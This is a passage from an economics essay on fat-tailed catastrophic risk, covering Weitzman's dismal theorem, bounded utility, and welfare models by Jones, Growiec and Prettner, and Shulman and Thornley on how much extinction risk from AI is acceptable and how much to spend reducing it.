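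β · E[C^(−γ)] = β · E[e^(−γY)].

If Y is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the price equals β·exp(−γμ + ½γ²s²), which is finite but very sensitive to s. With β = 1, γ = 2 and μ = 2, which makes median future consumption 7.4 times today's, the price is 0.14 when s is 1, 55 when s is 2 and 1.2 million when s is 3.

The analyst doesn't know s and must infer it from n past observations of Y, which Weitzman interprets loosely as the findings of n studies. Before seeing them, the analyst gives each possible s a weight proportional to 1/s, a common way to represent ignorance about a scale. (Weitzman allows 1/s^k for any k.) After the observations, the weight on large values of s still falls only like 1/s^(n+1). To get the price, the analyst averages exp(½γ²s²) using these weights. This exponential grows faster than any power of s, so the average is infinite for every finite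 n.

The same thing shows up in the forecast of Y. Averaging the normal curves over s gives a density proportional to

[1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+1)/2),

where v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. This is a *Student-t distribution*. It looks much like a normal distribution in the middle, but with 30 observations, a result five standard deviations below the centre is about 40 times as likely. Its tails fall like a power of y, while e^(−γy) grows exponentially as y falls. The average of e^(−γY), which statisticians call the *moment generating function* evaluated at −γ, is therefore infinite.

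Weitzman's theorem isn't limited to normal distributions. It can hold even if Y has a strict lower limit for any given s, because if we don't know s, we don't know the limit.

The starting weights matter, as Millner (2013) points out in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. Another standard way to represent ignorance gives weights on s that fall exponentially, and Millner argues that the forecast would then have a thin tail. But in the normal case the tail still isn't thin enough to make the price finite. With γ = 2, the price grows like e^(2s²), which is faster than a weight like e^(−s) falls. To get a finite price, the analyst has to treat large spreads as impossible or even rarer, and it is hard to see what data could justify that.

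### A floor under consumption

Weitzman didn't think anyone should pay an infinite price, so he made it finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, D, at which people die or civilisation ends. He set D by analogy with the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the money people give up for a small cut in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. His parameter λ is the equivalent value for civilisation, or even for life on Earth. When γ = 2, D = 1/(1 + λ).

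Weitzman put the VSL for an individual at very roughly 100 times yearly consumption, which implies a floor of about 1% of today's consumption. He thought λ was presumably much higher for civilisation, and λ = 1,000 gives a floor of about 0.1%. The table gives the price for these floors, with μ = 2, γ = 2, no discounting and an observed spread of 1.

| Floor under consumption | Spread known to be 1 | Spread estimated from 30 observations | Spread estimated from 3 observations |
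|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 0.14 | 0.20 | 46 |
| 0.1% of today's | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1,800 |
| None | 0.14 | infinite | infinite |

*Price today of one sure unit of future consumption.*

With 30 observations, the infinity hardly matters because it comes from extremely low levels of consumption. As consumption falls from its median, each successive outcome soon adds less to the price than the last, and the contributions grow again only below about 1/550,000 of the median. Any plausible floor on consumption excludes those outcomes. With three observations, the contributions grow from the start, so the floor almost completely determines the price. The theorem holds for any finite number of observations, but it matters in practice only when there is very little data.

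The floor also determines how much a society should pay to remove a risk. With γ = 2 and the utility of a catastrophe set to zero, the largest share of consumption worth paying to remove a catastrophe of probability q is qλ/(1 + qλ). In Weitzman's example, q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, so the share is 83%. With λ = 100, it would be 33%.

Other estimates depend similarly on the floor. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, describes a study by Newbold and Daigneault. In that study, preventing all warming is worth 10% of consumption a year if consumption can't fall below 0.5% of its current level, and 99% if the floor is one ten-millionth of the current level. Conte and Kelly add that the exact figure may not matter. They cite an estimate that eliminating carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output, so a willingness to pay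 10% already supports the same policy as an infinite one. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the cost of eliminating the risk from AI.

Setting λ is an ethical problem as well as an empirical one. The philosopher David Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, asks whether the value of civilisation is just the sum of the values of the lives in it, and whether that value can legitimately be based on how people behave around small personal risks. He describes an alternative by Simon Dietz, who capped losses at 99% of consumption in an existing climate model. The average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was between $224 and $445, compared with about $43 in a US government estimate from the same model with different assumptions. In one of Dietz's cases, the 5th to 95th percentile range was $21 to $1,862. The choice of discount rate and risk aversion still made a considerable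 difference, so the tail didn't dominate the results in the way Weitzman had suggested it might.

### An infinite price for the first unit

The price in the theorem applies only to the first, infinitely small unit of sure future consumption, so the total amount worth paying for a policy can still be finite. Suppose consumption next year will be the same as this year, except for a small chance that it is zero. Someone with γ = 2 would pay any price per unit for the first, infinitely small amount of sure consumption. But if savings survive the disaster, that person should save only 13% of this year's consumption when the chance of disaster is 1%, and 0.6% when it is one in a million. The price falls quickly once the first savings remove the possibility of having nothing.

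Larry Karp proved that a society able to transfer consumption to the future with certainty would never save more than half of its consumption, because saving more would make the present poorer than the worst possible future. Millner discusses this argument, as do Conte and Kelly.

Millner doubts that sure transfers exist. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but doesn't guarantee anyone food if it happens anyway. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange studied transfers that can fail, and Conte and Kelly summarise their result. If the transfer is likely enough to arrive in the worst cases, the best amount to give up is finite. As the transfer becomes less reliable, that amount rises until it is best to give up everything.

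In Millner's version, spending on emissions changes the tail of the temperature distribution. A common model of climate feedbacks gives warming a tail index of 1. If damage makes consumption c fall as the inverse square of warming, 1/c has a tail index of ½, and expected utility is minus infinity for γ of 1.5 or more. Expected utility is then finite only under a policy that makes the tail thin enough. If no affordable policy can do that, the amount worth paying has no limit short of everything.

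The two quantities can differ greatly under log utility, γ = 1. Utility is Y, and its average is μ as long as there are at least two observations. The first sure unit still has an infinite price, because E[e^(−Y)] is infinite. Yet this person would pay nothing to swap the uncertain future for one in which consumption is certain to equal its median, because both give an expected utility of μ.

### Objections from climate economics

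In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus accepts that the theorem is a useful warning but doubts that climate change meets its conditions. Nordhaus had built one of the main models of the costs of climate change, and Weitzman was criticising such models.

Nordhaus first looked for a physical limit on warming. An Antarctic ice core covers 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. A simple comparison of the two gives about 11°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which overstates the gas's effect because warming also releases carbon dioxide. Nordhaus therefore suggests cutting off the distribution at about 12°C.

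A limit on temperature doesn't limit harm, however. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, criticises standard models for assuming, among other things, that 10°C of warming would reduce world output by only 19%. After two centuries of 2% growth, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman thought warming of 10 to 20°C would "effectively destroy planet Earth as we know it". Millner agrees that the standard assumption is too mild, since it keeps consumption above zero even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. Millner also describes a further reply in Weitzman (2011), *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*. There, the infinity returns even with bounded temperatures if the discount rate is uncertain and warming lowers welfare directly,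 as a loss subtracted from the utility of consumption, instead of reducing consumption by a percentage.

Nordhaus also studied economic collapses, using ten-year declines in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He estimated a tail index of 4.2 for declines of at least 15% and 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for declines of more than 70%, the most extreme of which all came from Liberia. Taking an index of 3, he concluded that the theorem's price would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, which he considered unusually high. But 4 is the threshold for expected utility. Because his index describes the chance of exceeding each size of decline, the price is infinite from γ = 3.

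At γ = 2 his estimates still point to a finite price, though his estimate for the worst declines is too imprecise to settle the question. A more serious doubt is whether these collapses are a good guide to a global one, because Liberia's neighbours could still send food, whereas a global collapse might leave no country able to help.

Robert Pindyck also objects that a thin tail can justify as much action as a heavy one, or more. Conte and Kelly report that once he limited marginal utility, he could construct examples where people should pay more to avoid a thin-tailed risk than a heavy-tailed one. Weitzman's own figures show how this can happen. He fitted a Pareto and a normal distribution to the same middle estimates of warming. With greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, the Pareto gives a 3.2% chance of at least 10°C of warming, compared with 0.1% for the normal. But the normal gives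 a higher chance of at least 5°C, 29% compared with 25%. If 5°C is already about as bad as things can get, the thin-tailed forecast is more alarming.

### Whether to blame the utility function

Nordhaus points out that someone with CRRA utility and γ above 1 would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could end all consumption, even if the chance of a hit were one in 10^1,000,000. He takes this as a reason to assume that near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

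Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that Nordhaus used CRRA utility in all his modelling. If CRRA gives absurd results at the extremes, that supports Weitzman's point that the choice of function matters there. He adds that any change that removes the infinity leaves a large number that depends on the details of the change. This argument is a fair reply to an arbitrary floor, but it doesn't apply to every alternative. Millner tries a utility function in which relative risk aversion falls smoothly to zero as consumption does. In his example, the price varies by a factor of about 100 million as one parameter goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes for values above 1. Conte and Kelly found published estimates of that parameter both well above 1 and below zero.

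Giving each person a bounded utility function may not keep society's average utility bounded. In another of Millner's examples, each person's utility is −(v + c)^(−φ), which is finite at zero consumption, and φ differs between people. Suppose v is 0.1 and φ follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.5. Average utility is then minus infinity whenever consumption falls below about 3.5% of today's, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people dominates the average. This result depends on the scale on which utilities are added up. If everyone's fall from today's consumption to zero counted equally, the average would be finite.

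Millner also objects that the theorem lets average consumption approach zero without anyone dying. In reality most people would die long before it reached 1% of today's level. If the analyst adds up the value of each life instead of averaging over survivors, and the survivors still have enough to live on, the loss is at most the combined value of all lives, which may be enormous but is finite.

### How well the theorem fits AI

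Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as a tail event worth attention, but neither analyses the risk. Of the other items on his list, Weitzman worried less about asteroids because they have left a long record of collisions, and less about genetically modified crops because they have to compete with wild plants that evolution has already tested for millions of years. He saw no similar reason for reassurance about climate change.

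By those criteria AI looks more like climate change. There is no long record of AI catastrophes and no known principle that limits their size. Perhaps two past economic changes, the spread of farming and the industrial revolution, were similar in scale to transformative AI. That is close to the table's column for three observations, where the floor determines nearly all of the result. Weitzman roughly estimated a 1% chance of a climate cataclysm over two centuries, and the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100.

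However, the theorem is about a continuous range of outcomes, and human extinction is a single outcome. If extinction has probability q, expected utility depends only on the average value of q. An analyst who gives equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% can use 1.69%. Uncertainty about q can't make that average grow without bound, as uncertainty about s can, because a probability never exceeds 1. Weitzman's main mechanism, in which an unknown parameter fattens the tail, therefore has no effect here. With λ = 100 and γ = 2, his formula makes it worth paying 28% of a year's consumption to remove a 0.38% risk and 75% to remove a 3% risk. These very large amounts result from the values of λ and q and don't depend on the theorem.

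The theorem fits partial disasters better. If electricity, payments and food supply came to depend on AI systems and then failed, consumption might fall by half, by 90% or by 99%, and nobody knows how to assign probabilities across that range. A simulation of such a failure would have to include the worst of these outcomes. Weitzman recommends that climate models include falls in consumption up to at least 99% before cutting off the tail.

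The distribution of outcomes from AI also has a heavy upper tail. The Student-t distribution is symmetric, so not knowing s makes both enormous growth and collapse more likely, and expected future consumption, E[e^Y], is infinite. Expected utility is plus infinity for γ below 1 and minus infinity for γ above 1, because CRRA utility is then bounded above but not below. Two analysts with the same data and forecast could therefore reach opposite extremes because one uses γ = 0.9 and the other γ = 1.1. This is also true in Weitzman's climate model, but the policy there mainly aims to prevent bad outcomes, whereas building transformative AI could lead to very good or very bad ones.

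### Caution in which direction

Weitzman concluded that governments should be more cautious about emissions and should quickly find out how to thin the bad tail. He also asked how to compare that tail with the tails of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and admitted that he didn't know.

The same question is central for AI, because delay also has risks. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but it might also prevent one, for instance by speeding up vaccine development during a pandemic. If accelerating AI and delaying it both leave some chance of zero consumption, then without a floor both have an expected utility of minus infinity (for γ of at least 1), and the theorem can't rank them.

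A floor makes the comparison possible. Suppose that speeding up multiplies consumption by ten but carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, while delay leaves consumption unchanged and carries a 0.6% chance of a catastrophe that AI would have prevented. With γ = 2, expected utility is 0.99·(λ + 0.9) for speeding up and 0.994·λ for delay, so delay is better if λ is above about 223. If the probabilities were swapped, speeding up would be better for every λ. A higher value of civilisation makes the difference in risk matter more, but we still have to estimate which option is riskier.

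Taken literally, the theorem implies a high value for consumption that is certain to be available after a disaster. This supports keeping food stocks, backup power and payment systems that work without AI, as long as they would survive the disaster. They would be useful whether the disaster came from AI or from something AI could have prevented, so a government can value them without deciding whether AI development should go faster or slower.

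## Bounded utility and the value of life in AI cost-benefit models

A minimum level of consumption limits how much a disaster can count in a cost-benefit analysis, and a ceiling on utility limits how much gains can count. Economists who estimate how much extinction risk is worth accepting in exchange for growth from AI mostly get small numbers because they assume such a ceiling. Their estimates depend on how close people's current utility is to it.

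### Why Bernoulli's logarithm wasn't enough

In a 1728 letter about the St. Petersburg game, Gabriel Cramér proposed a ceiling on the value of money. He thought twenty million coins were worth no more to a sensible person than ten million, which makes the game's expected value finite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he knew this would be controversial, so he also suggested valuing each prize at its square root. Under that rule, more money always helps, but less and less, and a game with prizes of 1, 2, 4 coins and so on is as good as a sure 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm instead, which makes the version with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on as good as a sure $4.

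The logarithm also has a finite mean under any power-law tail, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable with θ = 1 has a mean of 1/α. In the earlier example of an AI boom with α = 0.67, the expected multiple of output is infinite, but its average logarithm is 1.5. Someone with logarithmic utility would therefore value the boom as much as a certain 4.5-fold increase in output.

Karl Menger showed in 1934 that expected utility can be infinite even when utility is logarithmic, if the prizes grow fast enough. Varma's *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities* describes a game in which the player wins exp(2^(n−1)) dollars if the first heads comes on flip n. The prizes start at $2.72, $7.39 and $55, and reach $79 trillion on the sixth flip. The logarithm of the nth prize is 2^(n−1) and its probability is 1/2^n, so every possible prize adds ½ to expected utility, which is therefore infinite.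 A similar game can be built for any utility function without an upper bound by choosing prizes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that mathematical errors invalidate Menger's conclusion. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that the proof can be repaired. The argument here needs only the sum above, which is infinite. Any sure payment has a finite logarithm, so someone who maximises expected logarithmic utility prefers Menger's game to any sure payment.

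The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must be bounded. The usual axioms of expected utility support this conclusion, mainly through one called *continuity*. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some lottery between A and C that is exactly as good as B. If A is Menger's game, no such lottery exists, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing has infinite expected utility. But *Utility need not be bounded*, a forum post, constructs a variant of the statistician Leonard Savage's axiom system that allows unbounded utility, so the case for a bound depends partly on which axioms one finds convincing.

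### The extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. He also considers a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

Set today's consumption per person to 1 and the utility of being dead to zero. For γ above 1, Jones uses CRRA utility with a constant ū added:

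u(c) = ū − c^(1−γ)/(γ−1)

In the utility function u(c) = ū − c^(1−γ)/(γ−1), with γ > 1, the last term shrinks to zero as consumption c grows, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. The value of ū is derived from what people pay to avoid dying. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, or roughly v = 6 times yearly consumption of about $40,000. If today's consumption is set to 1, an extra unit of consumption is also worth 1, so u(1) = v and ū = v + 1/(γ−1). With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption.

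If consumption would otherwise stay constant, a society should therefore accept up to a 1 in 7 chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. In general, the highest acceptable chance is 1/(1 + (γ−1)v).

But people will get richer without AI too, at a rate g, which makes the gamble less attractive. Let r = ρ − b + m be the rate at which future utility loses weight, where ρ is the discount rate, b the birth rate and m the death rate. Per person now alive, total utility without AI is

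∫ e^(−rt)·u(e^(gt)) dt = ū/r − 1/[(γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g)].

With infinite consumption and an extinction risk δ, it is (1 − δ)·ū/r. Setting the two equal and replacing ū by v + 1/(γ−1) gives the largest acceptable risk:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) · 1/(1 + (γ−1)g/(ρ − b + m))

Jones sets g to 2%, ρ − b to 1% and m to 1%. With γ = 2, the limit is 1/7 · 1/2, or 7.1%. With γ = 3, it is 1/13 · 1/3, or 2.6%. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

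| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

*Largest one-off extinction risk worth accepting in Jones's model.*

When γ is 2 or more, infinite consumption is barely better than 10% growth. The choice of γ therefore matters much more than the size of the boom.

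The limit also depends on a person's consumption. With γ = 2 and the same ceiling, someone on half of average American consumption should accept up to a 14% risk for infinite consumption, while someone on twice the average should accept up to 3.6%. Executives at an AI developer and a farmer in a poor country could therefore disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on every probability.

Jones compares using AI now with never using it, and notes that waiting until the risk is lower might be better than either. Using his numbers, suppose γ is 2, AI would bring infinite consumption, and the extinction risk is 5%. A year's delay means living that year at utility 6 instead of 7, but it also postpones the danger. The delay needs to lower the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, to 4.8%, to be worthwhile.

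### Why longer lives raise the limit

The acceptable risk jumps to about 30% at γ = 2 and 27% at γ = 3 if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. In the model, this raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

The ceiling applies to the utility of a year, so it doesn't limit the value of having more years. Halving the death rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the total utility of a future at the ceiling by a third. With γ = 2, that total rises from 350 to 467. The total without AI is 325, so the lowest acceptable chance of survival is 325/467, or about 70%, and the acceptable risk is about 30%. Infinite consumption adds little to this, since the acceptable risk would still be 26% if AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%.

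Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units" because both change the chance of being alive. But part of the gain from lower mortality comes from additional people, because he keeps the birth rate fixed and fewer deaths then make the population grow permanently faster.

The results become extreme when the future counts for more. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which might represent a patient planner and a high birth rate. If AI brings infinite consumption but no change in mortality, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. If ρ − b were −0.5%, r would be zero in the world with longer lives, total utility would be infinite, and the planner would again accept any risk short of certain extinction. Bounding each year's utility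 keeps the total finite only if the discounted number of years is also finite.

### What setting extinction to zero leaves out

With γ = 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, which has no lower bound and is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, the model implies that living on less than this is worse than being dead, but many people do live on less and presumably consider their lives worth living.

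Expected utility stays finite in the model because the worst outcome is extinction, which has a utility of zero. Suppose AI could instead leave everyone permanently at 1% of today's consumption. A year of life would then have a utility of 7 − 100 = −93. A 0.5% chance of that outcome would cancel the benefit of infinite consumption, compared with a 7.1% chance of extinction. At 0.1% of today's consumption, a 0.05% chance would be enough. If consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero and its distribution had a heavy enough tail there, expected utility would be minus infinity, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

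An analyst can also bound losses, but must choose the bound. For the running example, suppose the harm from a loss of x billion dollars is K·(1 − e^(−x/K)), which is close to x for small losses and never exceeds K. With K at $100 trillion, the expected harm is $2.1 billion a year, and with K at $10,000 trillion it is $5.6 billion. Capping the loss at those amounts gave $2.3 billion and $6.1 billion. A smooth bound thus depends on a judgment about the worst case just as much as a cap does.

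### How close people already are to the ceiling

The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, addresses nearly the same question as Jones but finds a much lower limit on acceptable extinction risk. Their planner compares 1.75% growth without transformative AI to 30% growth with it. With γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With γ = 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

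Growiec and Prettner measure consumption C as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and their utility function is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 1.5, utility rises from zero at the minimum towards an upper limit of 2. Their results fit this formula only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, as it would be if someone entered yearly consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar a year. People would then already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so growth could hardly improve their lives.

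The table recalculates their main case for lower multiples.

| Today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum | Share of maximum utility already reached | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 75% | 6 | 16% |
| 100 | 90% | 18 | 6.2% |
| 47,000 | 99.5% | about 430 | 0.28% |

*γ = 1.5, 3% discounting, growth of 30% with AI and 1.75% without.*

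The first row matches Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The last row implies that people value a year of life at about 430 years of consumption, far more than their behaviour suggests. The 0.28% limit therefore seems much too low for a model of this kind, although a planner who cared about extinction for reasons beyond the deaths could still arrive at it.

The paper's finding that reducing the risk is worth a lot depends less on the ceiling. With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner find it worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The figure is still 77% if today's consumption is 100 times the minimum instead of 47,000 times.

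With γ = 0.7, utility has no ceiling and total utility can be infinite. At 30% growth and 3% discounting, it is infinite with AI, so the planner would accept any risk below 100%. At 0.2% discounting, it is infinite even without AI, so Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison as undefined.

### Objections to a ceiling on value

A common complaint about bounded utility is that people near the ceiling become almost indifferent to enormous improvements. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone who consumes $400,000 a year has a utility of 6.9 out of a possible 7. That person should accept at most a 1.4% chance of losing a year of life in exchange for infinite consumption during that year.

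A bounded utility function may be reasonable for money. It can keep rising, as 7 − 1/c does, so it need not make people indifferent to gains above a certain amount, as Cramér's first proposal did. But Robert Aumann, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that a prize could be a religious or aesthetic experience, or research with spectacular results, rather than a commodity. Such things need not lose value the way money does.

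Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, also allowed for exceptions in which a richer man values a sum more than a poorer man does. His example is a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. Bernoulli thought such cases extremely rare. A treatment for ageing that only a much richer society could afford would be a similar case, and a significant one.

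Jones estimates the ceiling on utility from what people now pay for small improvements in safety, extrapolating along a curve to levels of consumption that nobody has experienced. If AI made possible lives twice as good as that curve allows at any level of consumption, the ceiling would be 14 instead of 7, and the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would be 54% instead of 7.1%. I think this is more a reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling than a reason to reject having one.

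Another objection applies to bounding the total value of the world instead of the utility of each person's year: it can make our choices depend on people we can't affect, which seems odd. Suppose the value of N billion good lives is N/(N + 10), and the choice is between 10 billion lives for certain and a 50% chance of 30 billion. The certain option has a value of 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. Now suppose 100 billion people already live good lives in a distant galaxy, and nothing we do affects them. The certain option then has a value of 0.917 and the gamble 0.919, so the gamble is better.

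Using 1 − e^(−N/10) instead avoids this. Adding the distant people then shrinks the difference between any two options by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But this function gives so little extra value to large gains that it ranks 100 billion lives for certain above a 99.99% chance of any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas found this timidity in every bounded theory. Jones's model avoids both problems because it adds up utility over people and years without limiting the total, which is also why longer lives can make the total infinite.

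### Pricing extinction with the value of a statistical life

In the later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much safety is worth. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP in response.

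Whether spending is worthwhile also depends on how well it works. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here δ is the extinction risk that remains, η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. At this share, the last dollar spent prevents deaths worth one dollar.

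The baseline has a 1% extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending one full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Jones sets γ to 2 and counts only people now alive. Each person's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption today ($10 million divided by $56,000), or about 122 after adjusting for discounting and the ten-year delay. Spending on safety also leaves people poorer, so each remaining dollar matters more to them, which lowers the value of life, V, to about 103. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The formula then gives 0.275 · 0.0067 · 103 ≈ 0.19 ≈ 0.158/0.842.

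Halving the initial risk to 0.5% lowers the best share to 8.3%, and doubling the risk to 2% raises the best share to 23.2%. At a risk of 0.1%, the best share would be zero, because even the first dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar's worth of deaths.

Since these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the extinction risk uniformly from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending can eliminate from 0% to 100%, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, with similar ranges for the effectiveness of spending and the time until the danger arrives. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was zero in 33.1% of draws and at least 1% in 65.1%.

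Every input has a uniform distribution over a finite range, so heavy tails can't arise. If an analyst added one, the average best share wouldn't reveal it, because the best share is below 100% in every draw and its average is therefore always finite. If the value at stake had an infinite mean, the expected benefit of spending a little more would be infinite at any share below 100%, but the simulation would still produce an ordinary-looking percentage.

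Averaging the best responses across draws also doesn't give the best response for a planner who doesn't know which draw is real. Suppose the extinction risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The best spending shares in the two cases are zero and 23.2%, which average 11.6%, but a planner facing the average risk of 1% should spend 15.8%. The average of the best shares can also be too high. If there is a 90% chance of no risk and a 10% chance of a 1% risk, the best shares average 1.6%, but the average risk is only 0.1%, so the planner should spend nothing.

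If the period is fixed at ten years and the other inputs vary over Jones's ranges, the best single share is about 12% of GDP. This is about 50% higher than the 8.1% average, so the simulation probably understates the share that Jones's assumptions support.

### From small personal risks to everyone dying

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from what people pay for smoke alarms, how much more they earn in dangerous jobs, or what they say they would pay to reduce a risk. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that these risks are often around 1 in 10,000 a year. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid such a risk has a VSL of $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 50% risk of death would be worth $5 million, which the same person can't pay without having that much money.

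Jones's model allows for this, since people in it become less willing to pay as they get poorer. The effect is moderate for a 1% risk. If their willingness to pay didn't fall, optimal spending in the baseline would be about 21% of GDP instead of 15.8%.

Extinction also differs from many separate deaths. Someone who takes a dangerous job usually expects their children and friends to survive, and may care about that more than about the extra pay. Jones acknowledges that his earlier model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people consider extinction worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest this view has an evolutionary origin, since a family line can survive one member's death through its other members but cannot survive everyone dying at once. If extinction is worse, a VSL estimated from job risks is too low for it, though nobody knows by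 how much.

Shulman and Thornley stay closer to the risks that VSL studies measure. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With up to nine billion people alive, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800.

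For 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to people already alive. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred figures (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and 3% discounting), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

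The argument's weak point is its assumption that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of possible worlds that fit our evidence and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This is a plausible guess, but no data support it directly. With their cautious figures, the measures would still break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points. The AI measures account for up to $10 billion of the cost, so the total is little help in judging whether they are worthwhile on their own. At the same cautious values, they would need to lower the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points to justify that $10 billion.

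### Counting future generations

Both calculations count mainly people now alive. Jones then adds one future generation as large as today's population and values each new life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the best share of GDP to spend from 15.8% to 29.5%. With ten such generations, his formula gives about 49%, and with a thousand, about 83%. The share never reaches 100%, because that would leave present people with nothing to live on, which CRRA utility treats as infinitely bad.

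Shulman and Thornley say arguments from future generations "overshoot". Suppose the future could hold 100 trillion people and each life is worth $7 million. Lowering extinction risk by one in a billion would then save 100,000 lives on average, worth $700 billion. A government that reasoned this way could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley doubt voters would keep it in office.

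Economists usually prevent this by discounting, but discounting can give the distant future too little weight. With γ = 1.5 and 3% discounting, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would accept AI that is certain to cause human extinction, as long as the extinction happens at least 196 years later. At that rate, a year of life 196 years from now counts for 0.28% as much as one today, so certain extinction then is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction now.

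Without discounting, expected total utility can be infinite even if the utility of each year is bounded, because the expected length of the future can be infinite. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives an example in which the chance that humanity survives to year t falls like 1/t. Extinction is then certain eventually, but the expected number of years before it is infinite because survival time has a tail index of 1.

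Shulman and Thornley would instead include future generations through what present people are willing to pay for them. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. This value is always finite, since people can't pay more than they have. But it measures how much present people care about the future, and someone who thinks future lives matter as much as present ones will regard it as far too low.

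## Comparing options when the expected difference is undefined

Bounded utility keeps the expected gains and harms from AI finite. If an analyst instead counts every dollar or every life equally, and the gains and harms both have infinite means, the net mean is undefined. Capping the gains and harms produces a finite estimate, but that estimate depends on where the analyst sets the two caps.

The Cauchy distribution is the simplest example. Its density, 1/(π(1 + x²)), is symmetric about zero. If an analyst leaves out payoffs below −M and above +2M, the mean is

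∫ x/(π(1 + x²)) dx, from −M to 2M, = (1/2π) · ln[(1 + 4M²)/(1 + M²)].

Cutting at −M and +2M gives a value that approaches (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22, as M grows. Cutting at −M and +M gives exactly 0, and cutting at −2M and +M gives about −0.22. Raising M doesn't remove the differences between these results, even when the cuts leave out less than a billionth of the probability.

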